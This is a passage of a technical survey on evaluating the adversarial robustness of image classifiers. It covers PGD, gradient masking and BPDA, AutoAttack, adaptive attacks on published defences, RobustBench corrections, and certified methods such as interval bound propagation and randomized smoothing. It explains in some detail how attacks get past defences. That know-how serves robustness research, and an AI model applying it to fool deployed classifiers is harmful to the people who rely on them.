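Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any colour value that has left the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack proceeds as follows:

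1. Choose a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then start again from another random point if time allows.

The image counts as a failure if any run produces a wrong label. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a red value of 120 might start at 125. Two upward steps take it to 127 and then 129, and the projection cuts it back to 128. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come down again. The fast gradient sign method cannot reverse a change this way because it takes a single step of size ε, using the gradient at the original image.

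PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, but there may be a higher one elsewhere within the perturbation budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues attacked individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attacker using only gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does, though they conceded that isolated ones could exist.

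The experiment covered both normally and adversarially trained networks, and for both kinds, following the gradient increases the loss. But many small input changes can fool a network even when its gradients don't help an attack find them.

### Gradient masking

Researchers use the term gradient masking when a network lacks gradients that are useful for an attack. Carlini and colleagues stress that masking can make an attack fail without removing any of the harmful changes to the input. Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design makes masking inevitable and distinguished three causes.

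Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Almost everywhere, a tiny change to a pixel then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. The rounding may even help an attacker, because moving a value from 119 to 121 changes the rounded value from 112 to 128. To avoid the zero gradient, Athalye and colleagues use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They run the image through the real defence, but when they compute the gradient they replace the step without a useful derivative with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For rounding, this can be the identity function, since the rounded image is close to the original.

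Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the input or the network each time the classifier runs. The gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws, a technique known as Expectation over Transformation. Some other defences run a long computation before classifying the image, and gradients traced back through it may vanish or explode. For these defences, Athalye and colleagues search over a different variable, chosen so that every image it generates passes through the defensive computation unchanged.

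Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attack, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, in some cases when the defence was tested without the adversarial training that the original paper had combined with it. The partly broken defence kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues argue that its underlying principle offers no robustness and that imperfections in practice stopped the theoretically best attack from working. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

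Athalye and colleagues also list five symptoms of masking:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds harmful changes that a gradient attack missed.
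- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

Each symptom means that a search missed adversarial examples that must exist or that a weaker search found. The absence of symptoms is less informative because the list does not describe every case of masking, as Athalye and colleagues said when they proposed it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. A review in *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain settings of batch size, learning rate and its trade-off parameter.

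### Watching the attack as it runs

When the final accuracy is misleading, the path of the attack might still show whether the network is really robust. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Durgule trained a network with two convolutional layers in three ways and measured its adversarial accuracy using 20-step PGD with three random starts.

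| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Adversarial accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded the whole path of a single PGD run for 3,000 correctly labelled images per network to study the loss after each step, the angle between successive gradients, and the step at which the label first became wrong.

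Under attacks at ε = 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses that differed by only 0.052. This is expected, since their adversarial accuracy at that ε differs by barely two points. Durgule instead contrasts the curves with the 60-point difference in adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.2 and concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. That comparison needed curves recorded at ε = 0.2, which Durgule collected but did not use for the main analysis.

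The result for gradient directions is more convincing. Durgule used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to measure how closely successive gradients align. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The two networks had almost the same adversarial accuracy at the smaller budget despite this large difference in alignment, and the one with less aligned gradients was, if anything, more robust.

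The step of first failure separated the networks best. The ordinary network misclassified most images after the first update, while the network trained at ε = 0.2 classified many correctly throughout all 20. This measure is close to adversarial accuracy, though, because the share of images that never fail equals the accuracy under that one run, except for any images that fail and then return to the right label. A network that masks its gradients would also score well on it. The study used only one small architecture and only PGD, and did not check the results with a different kind of attack.

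### The four parts of AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which combines four different attacks and counts an image as correct only if all of them fail. The attacks' settings are all fixed in advance, so nobody has to tune them for each defence.

It starts with APGD-CE, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. Croce and Hein had found that the result of ordinary PGD depends heavily on a step size fixed by the user, and that its loss levels off after a few steps, so running it for longer may achieve little. APGD begins with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints, which for a run of 100 steps fall at steps 22, 41, 57 and so on, it asks whether at least 75% of the recent steps raised the loss. If they did not, or if the best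 loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. The "CE" stands for cross-entropy, the loss that networks usually minimise in training:

CE = −log p_y

where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the true class.

Cross-entropy has two defects as a loss for an attacker to maximize. First, it can be higher for a correct prediction than for a wrong one. If the true class has probability 0.30 and nine others have about 0.08 each, the loss is 1.20 and the prediction is correct. If the true class has 0.45 and a single rival has 0.55, the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. Second, its gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. A network computes a score, or logit, for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.84. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves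 every decision unchanged, but the probability becomes so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient to zero.

Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, now ranked 86 on RobustBench. PGD was nearly useless against it because almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD effective without changing any predicted label.

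AutoAttack's next component, targeted APGD-DLR, therefore uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form it is

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the true class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is positive only if the label is wrong. Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so scores of 3, 1 and 0 give −0.67 before and after. The targeted version aims in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, with a slightly different denominator. The change of loss mattered more than the automatic step size. Over 43 models, APGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR, whereas the best fixed-step version of PGD left 54.84% and 50.47%.

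The remaining two attacks guard against failures that both versions of APGD might share. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the true class and a target class, instead of raising a loss within a fixed budget. It uses gradients of the scores, but it has worked on some models with masked gradients. Square Attack uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it merely by masking the model's gradients. It submits up to 5,000 randomly altered versions of the image, reads the scores and keeps the changes that help.

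The results for four CIFAR-10 defences show how badly a single attack can fail. All figures except the ranks come from Croce and Hein. The two columns on the right give the accuracy that remains after all four attacks and the accuracy that the defence's own paper reported.

| Current RobustBench rank | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
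| 79, by Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| 86, with vanishing gradients | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| 94, k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| 97, the 93.79% model above | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |

FAB broke no images for the rank 94 model, whose clean accuracy is 79.28%, while Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks. On the rank 97 model the order was reversed, and Square Attack alone would have given an adversarial accuracy of 71%. Across Croce and Hein's evaluation of non-random defences, targeted APGD-DLR was the most dependable attack. It was less than 12 points worse than the best of the four on every model, while the gap reached 89 points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

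### Retesting published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 models without random components, adversarial accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than in the original paper. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Some papers had tested only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not the large drops.

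The median drop was about four points, so a typical paper's estimate was slightly too high, and a minority were far too high. These large overestimates distorted comparisons between defences the most. The highest adversarial accuracy reported in the CIFAR-10 papers at 8/255 was 68.7%. AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%, below the 44.04% of the much older model by Mądry and colleagues. Ranking the defences by their published figures would have put one of the weaker ones first.

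Defences with random components fared worse. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to them by averaging 20 gradients at each step and leaving out FAB. FAB's altered inputs lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo the misclassification. Adversarial accuracy fell in all nine tests, by more than 10 percentage points in seven of them and by more than 25 in three.

AutoAttack has since become the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still described it as the standard tool of RobustBench. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence and said explicitly that it was not the ultimate attack. They chose its four components and fixed settings with knowledge of the defences that existed in 2020.

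### Adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies how a defence works, forms a hypothesis about why existing attacks fail against it, and builds a search that avoids the obstacle. By 2020 nearly every paper on a new defence included some form of adaptive attack. To test whether these attacks were good enough, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked 13 defences from three leading conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas. They reduced accuracy substantially below the claimed figure for all 13, and for most it fell to the level of a baseline model without the defence.

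The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the original papers' attacks. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without checking whether it suited the new one. Another was to maximise a loss that did not correspond to a successful attack, so even a perfect search would have failed. Several papers also claimed that their defence worked better when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues often found the combination less robust than adversarial training alone, because a weak attack during training had given the network poor examples to learn from.

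One of the 13 was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the network's predictions change abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. Its designers intended this to stop gradient attacks. Square Attack's success against it, shown in the table above, is the second of the five symptoms of masking.

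Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) challenges this with a program that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts. Of the 24 defences tested, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for 10 and did about as well or better on the other 14. The program improves on a fixed set of attacks, but its parts come from attacks that people had already devised, so it is unclear how it would perform when breaking a defence requires a part it lacks.

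A defence with "dummy" classes is such a case for AutoAttack. On a task with ten classes, the network has 20 outputs, and each real class has a dummy partner. Training steers altered images of dogs towards "dummy dog", and at the end the classifier reports a dummy class as its real partner. An ordinary attack tries to make some other output exceed the score for "dog". The easiest way is usually to raise "dummy dog", which the classifier then translates back to "dog", so the attack has achieved its own goal without causing an error. To cause one, it must raise a third class above both:

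max(z_dog, z_dummy dog) < highest score among the other classes.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that lowers both scores and adjusts the weight between them as it runs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a leading defence of this type has an adversarial accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack but 29.52% under DAWA. The defence's gradients are usable, but AutoAttack's estimate was at least 29 points too high because it optimised the wrong objective.

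### RobustBench and its corrections

The organisers of RobustBench try to combine a uniform test with adaptive ones. They evaluate each submitted model themselves with AutoAttack and admit only models that the test can be expected to handle. According to Croce and colleagues, a classifier must in general have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These conditions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. A submission also needs a public paper and the trained network. The organisers may temporarily list a model without the network, but they mark its result as unverified.

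These three conditions exclude some defences that may be sound, which Croce and colleagues accept in order to make the comparison reliable. The conditions also fail to rule out some problems, such as dummy classes.

The leaderboard therefore has separate columns for accuracy under AutoAttack and for the best-known adversarial accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any recorded evaluation. It ranks models by the best-known figure. Another column flags results that may be unreliable. AutoAttack flags a result if Square Attack lowers adversarial accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished, since a black-box attack should rarely succeed where white-box attacks have failed.

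In the April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for 8/255, the two accuracy columns differ for 16 of 99 models. The difference is at most 0.13 points for 11 of them and more than one point for only four, each of which has an unusual component. Three of these four were built by adding that component to another network on the list, and the last column gives that other network's best-known accuracy.

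| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 2, MeanSparse added to rank 1 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| Rank 7, MeanSparse added to rank 4 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Rank 16, neural ODE block added to rank 11 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| Rank 94, k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | none listed |

MeanSparse is an operator that makes a trained network's internal features sparser. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise the adversarial accuracy of the best network on the leaderboard by 1.57 points. Running both versions of APGD with BPDA, which replaces the operator with a smoother function when computing gradients, lowered that accuracy to 73.10%, 0.61 points below the network without MeanSparse. A neural ODE block, a layer whose output is the solution of a differential equation, seemed to add almost five points. But when evaluators also tested the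 modified network on adversarial images made with APGD on the original network, its accuracy fell to more than two points below the original's.

In all three cases the apparent gain became a loss. This doesn't prove that the additions do harm, because the figures for the original networks are also upper bounds and might fall under further attack.

For k-Winners-Take-All, the organisers lowered the estimate of adversarial accuracy mainly by running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. The estimate fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, whereas the defence's paper had reported 52.4%. Tramèr and colleagues had already measured 0.16% on a different network with the same defence.

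The flag marks the k-Winners-Take-All and neural ODE entries but neither of the MeanSparse entries. It compares AutoAttack's four components, so it cannot detect a weakness that all four miss. For 32 models, mostly older ones, the column reads "Unknown". Matching figures in the two accuracy columns are also weak evidence that AutoAttack's estimate is accurate, because they may only mean that nobody has submitted a better attack.

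### Differences between versions of the same attack

Two evaluations that report the same attack may have run different versions of it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a version of AutoAttack that needs less compute, without FAB and with 40 steps instead of 100, and its accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. That difference is comparable to the 0.61 points between the top two entries on the leaderboard.

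Software can make a much larger difference. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that tests attacks instead of defences. The paper gives three reasons why published comparisons of attacks are unreliable: researchers choose different models and measures of success, library developers rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and some attacks use far more computation than others through restarts or repeated tuning. AttackBench tests every attack on the same models with the same limit on queries, where each forward or backward pass through the network counts as a query. It also keeps the best altered image found during a run, whereas many libraries return only the last one.

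The benchmark by Cinà and colleagues covers 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its main measure, optimality, compares each attack's results over a range of budgets with the best that any attack achieved. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best result at every budget. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library but 26% in another library, ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crash or mishandle class labels.

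A researcher who tested a defence with the weaker version of APGD could truthfully report that the defence withstood APGD, but the result would overstate the defence's adversarial accuracy. Bugs in an attack usually cause errors in this direction, because a broken search finds fewer harmful changes. Even the best score in AttackBench is relative to the other attacks in the collection, so a harmful change that all 102 attacks miss does not lower any attack's score.

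## Certified accuracy as a lower bound

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an attack missing a harmful change to a handwritten 8. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts could not make a network misread it at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a change of the same size that turned the answer into a 2. A certificate excludes this possibility. It is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the network's label for a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that have a certificate and a correct label, so

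certified accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

An image counts toward certified accuracy only if its predicted label is correct, because a certificate alone shows just that the label stays the same under the allowed perturbations. A classifier that labels every input "deer" would have a certificate for every CIFAR-10 image, but its certified accuracy would be 10%.

Exact certification methods determine whether a harmful change exists, while conservative methods either prove that none exists or give no answer. Exact methods can also run out of time. Gowal and colleagues allowed their solver ten minutes per image and counted every unsettled image as a failure. Certified accuracy can therefore fall below adversarial accuracy because some safe images have not been proven safe.

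### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation is a conservative certification method for ℓ∞ budgets. For each neuron, it computes an interval that contains the neuron's value for every allowed input. In a linear layer with weights W, the centres of the intervals pass through the layer as ordinary inputs would, and the half-widths r become |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then sets any negative endpoint to zero.

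Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, two hidden units and a score for each of two classes:

| Quantity | Unmodified input | Interval at ε = 0.05 | Interval at ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| x₂ | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.32 to 0.48 |
| a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.84 to 1.16 |
| b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
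| "Cat" score = 2a − b | 1.80 | 1.50 to 2.10 | 1.32 to 2.28 |
| "Dog" score = a + b | 1.20 | 1.00 to 1.40 | 0.88 to 1.52 |

At ε = 0.05, the lowest possible "cat" score is above the highest possible "dog" score, which proves that the label stays "cat". At ε = 0.08, the two intervals overlap, so the method cannot certify the label. The label still cannot change, because "cat" minus "dog" equals 3x₂ − x₁ throughout this range and never falls below 3 × 0.32 − 0.68 = 0.28. The intervals overlap because the lowest "cat" score requires a = 0.84 while the highest "dog" score requires a = 1.16, and a cannot have both values.

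Gowal and colleagues remove part of this slack by bounding the difference between the scores directly. Here the difference is a − 2b, which is at least 0.84 − 0.72 = 0.12, so the certificate succeeds. In this network, the plain method certifies the label for budgets below 0.06 and the improved one does so for budgets below 0.10, although no perturbation actually changes the label for any budget below 0.15.

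In an ordinary deep network, the intervals get looser with each layer, until the final ones are too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues therefore added a training loss computed from the intervals' worst case, in which the true class has its lowest possible score and every other class has its highest. They raised ε gradually from zero during training. Networks trained this way have much tighter intervals. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, interval bounds alone certified 31.56% of the test images, while an exact solver, which fell back on a relaxed problem when it ran out of time, certified 32.04%. At 2/255 the figures were 44.12% and 50.02%, so interval bounds failed to certify about one in eight of the images the solver could.

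### A network whose adversarial accuracy is almost known

The five-layer network at rank 92 on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Out of 10,000 test images, it classifies 3,264 correctly under attack, and proofs cover 3,224 of those, so only 40 images are unresolved. The leaderboard lists no certified accuracy for the top-ranked model, whose adversarial accuracy could in principle be anywhere from zero to 73.71%.

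The top-ranked model can still be the better choice despite its wider range. A new attack would have to make it misclassify more than half of the images that survived existing attacks to bring its robust accuracy down to the five-layer network's. The five-layer network's robust accuracy is known almost exactly, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

### Randomized smoothing

Interval bounds have to pass through every layer of a network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a new classifier built around the network instead, and need to know nothing about the network's layers. Let f be the original network, or base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of the input:

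g(x) = the class c with the largest P[f(x + η) = c], where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Suppose that f chooses the top class with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2. Then g gives the same label for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that is consistent with p. For a change δ, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, and its probability of choosing the top class falls to

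Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.75 at worst, and a change of length 0.64 can lower it to 0.50, beyond which another class may become more likely. A deep network cannot do worse than this linear classifier, so the radius holds for any architecture. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

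Nobody can compute the probability exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They ran the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top class and on another 100,000 to estimate its probability. For p they used a lower confidence bound at the 99.9% level. To obtain p = 0.9, the base classifier has to predict the top class on about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies. If the bound is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains.

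The guarantee is statistical. For each input, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g's label can change, so over 10,000 images the expected number of false certificates is at most 10. The guarantee covers only g, and the base classifier remains as vulnerable as before. A working system must also estimate g's label by sampling, and it may abstain. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of unmodified images with 100 noisy copies per image and on 1% with 10,000. Even within the certified radius, an attacker can cause abstentions by pushing the two leading classes close to a tie.

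Stronger noise makes larger radii possible but destroys detail that the classifier needs, as the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on the probability is 0.99993, which gives a maximum radius of 3.8σ. Another row in the published table lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5. The maximum radius at that noise level is 1.9, so the row probably lists the wrong σ.

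### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

For ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10, two recent methods combine interval bounds with a "teacher", an adversarially trained network that guides the training of a certifiable one. In AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced, the new network learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the originals. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), matches the teacher's internal features. Melis and colleagues compare both with earlier methods:

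| ℓ∞ budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Interval bounds alone | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Interval bounds alone | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is nine points higher than that of well-tuned interval training. At 8/255 it is only about half a point higher, although clean accuracy is five points higher. SortNet, an earlier network with a specialised architecture, has the best certified accuracy at 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack is 68.39% for the AD-CERT network at 2/255 and 36.69% for the one at 8/255, so their adversarial accuracies are known to within 3.3 and 0.9 points respectively.

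SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz network, so its output never changes by more than its input does. More generally, if a two-class network decides by the sign of a score s(x), and the score changes by at most K times the size of any change to the input, then no input change smaller than |s(x)|/K can change the label. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applies this idea to ℓ2 budgets with networks of up to two billion parameters.

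| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 rows are for one network, trained with extra synthetic images, and the ImageNet rows are for two networks trained for different budgets. The CIFAR-10 figures are high partly because the budgets are small. A certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 also covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 1.95/255, since changing all 3,072 colour values by that amount gives an ℓ2 length of 108/255. The 55.8% in the table is therefore also a certified accuracy for an ℓ∞ budget of 1.95/255, almost the same budget at which AD-CERT reaches 65.08%.

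On ImageNet at radius 1, the 22.4% is the best result among Lipschitz networks in the comparison by Hu and colleagues, but the 2019 smoothed classifier reached 37% with higher clean accuracy. The smoothed figure comes from 500 test images, which is too few for a precise estimate but enough to establish a lead of this size. The Lipschitz network's guarantee, however, has no failure probability and requires no sampling.

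Smoothing has also improved since 2019. One successful variant uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradual denoising, to remove the noise before a second network classifies the image. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to do both jobs in a single pass. They report ImageNet certified accuracies 5.3% higher on average than those of diffusion-based smoothing, with 1/85 of the computation.

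*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports higher absolute figures for its method, HyCAS, than for the baselines selected for comparison. Certified accuracy is 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, with clean accuracies of 85.4% and 72.3% that may belong to a different noise level. HyCAS's figures are hard to rank against those of ordinary smoothing. One of them is 8.52% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25. Certifying that radius, which is 8σ, with the formula of Cohen and colleagues would take about 10¹⁶ samples per image, so the result must depend on a different argument.

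### Why large networks are hard to certify

An exact solver may have to consider both states of every ReLU that the attacker could switch on or off, and 100 such units have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of states. When Melis and colleagues ran a modern verifier on their adversarially trained teachers, it failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They list the teachers' certified accuracy as approximately zero, but ten images are too few to establish that, because a verifier that could certify 20% of all images would still fail on ten in a row about one time in nine. Checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at that time limit, however, could take 116 days.

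Conservative methods are faster, but their bounds loosen with depth. A simple Lipschitz bound multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input. If 20 layers can each stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the bound for the whole network is about 3,300, even if the layers never all stretch the same change that much. Smoothing avoids this problem but takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, and Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes for a later diffusion-based method.

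Researchers who develop certified defences reply that networks can be designed to suit the proof. Interval training is one example, and it can be faster than adversarial training. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training. Hu and colleagues build their layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of any change, so the product of the layers' bounds stays at 1 however many layers there are. On a 400-class version of ImageNet at radius 1, making their layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

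Training a network to make its robustness easier to prove usually lowers both its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack. At 8/255, the AD-CERT network has 53.69% clean accuracy and 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, while its teacher, which has the same architecture, has 73.55% and 41.99%. In return, the AD-CERT network is provably robust on 35.84% of images. Melis and colleagues note that training with more precise bounds has consistently given worse results than training with intervals, so they are not an easy remedy. Earlier work attributes the worse results to a loss that is harder to minimise.

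Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates can mislead users even when the mathematics is sound. For instance, an ℓp certificate is unlikely to cover a rotated image. In deployment the true label is unknown, and an image that an attacker has already altered can be certified with the wrong label. Publishing the radii can also help attackers by showing them how far they need to move an image. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate is informative if the attacker is known to stay within the certified budget. The classifier then gives the received image the same label as the original, although that label may have been wrong from the start.

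## How the result depends on the size and kind of perturbation

An adversarial accuracy, whether it comes from an attack or a proof, applies to one norm and one budget. The top RobustBench model's adversarial accuracy of 73.71% is for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Even if that figure is exact, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 73.71% to its clean accuracy of 93.68% at 2/255, and anywhere from zero to 73.71% at 16/255. A robustness curve plots adversarial accuracy against the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed such curves as a replacement for "point-wise" measures, which give the accuracy at a single budget.

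For each input x, let d(x) be the size of the smallest harmful change, meaning the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel x. If the classifier already mislabels x, then d(x) = 0. The curve is

ρ(ε) = P[d(x) > ε].

Adversarial accuracy ρ(ε) equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and can only fall or stay level as the perturbation size ε grows. Suppose a test set has five images, and the smallest perturbations that cause misclassification are 0, 1.5, 3, 6 and 10, in units of 1/255. The first image is misclassified without any perturbation, so clean accuracy is 80%. Adversarial accuracy is 60% at 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255.

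### How minimum-norm attacks trace the curve

PGD looks for a harmful change within a fixed budget, so tracing a curve with it means running it again at every budget. A minimum-norm attack solves a different problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel an image, and returns the size of the smallest one it finds. The fraction of images for which this size is above ε is the adversarial accuracy at ε, so a single run gives the accuracy at any ε. Szegedy and colleagues used an attack of this kind in 2013, and FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, is another.

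The attack in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) adjusts its perturbation budget as it runs. It tracks the margin L, the score of the true class minus the highest other score, which is negative once the classifier mislabels the input.

1. While no harmful change has turned up, estimate the distance to the decision boundary from the margin and its gradient, and set the budget to that estimate.
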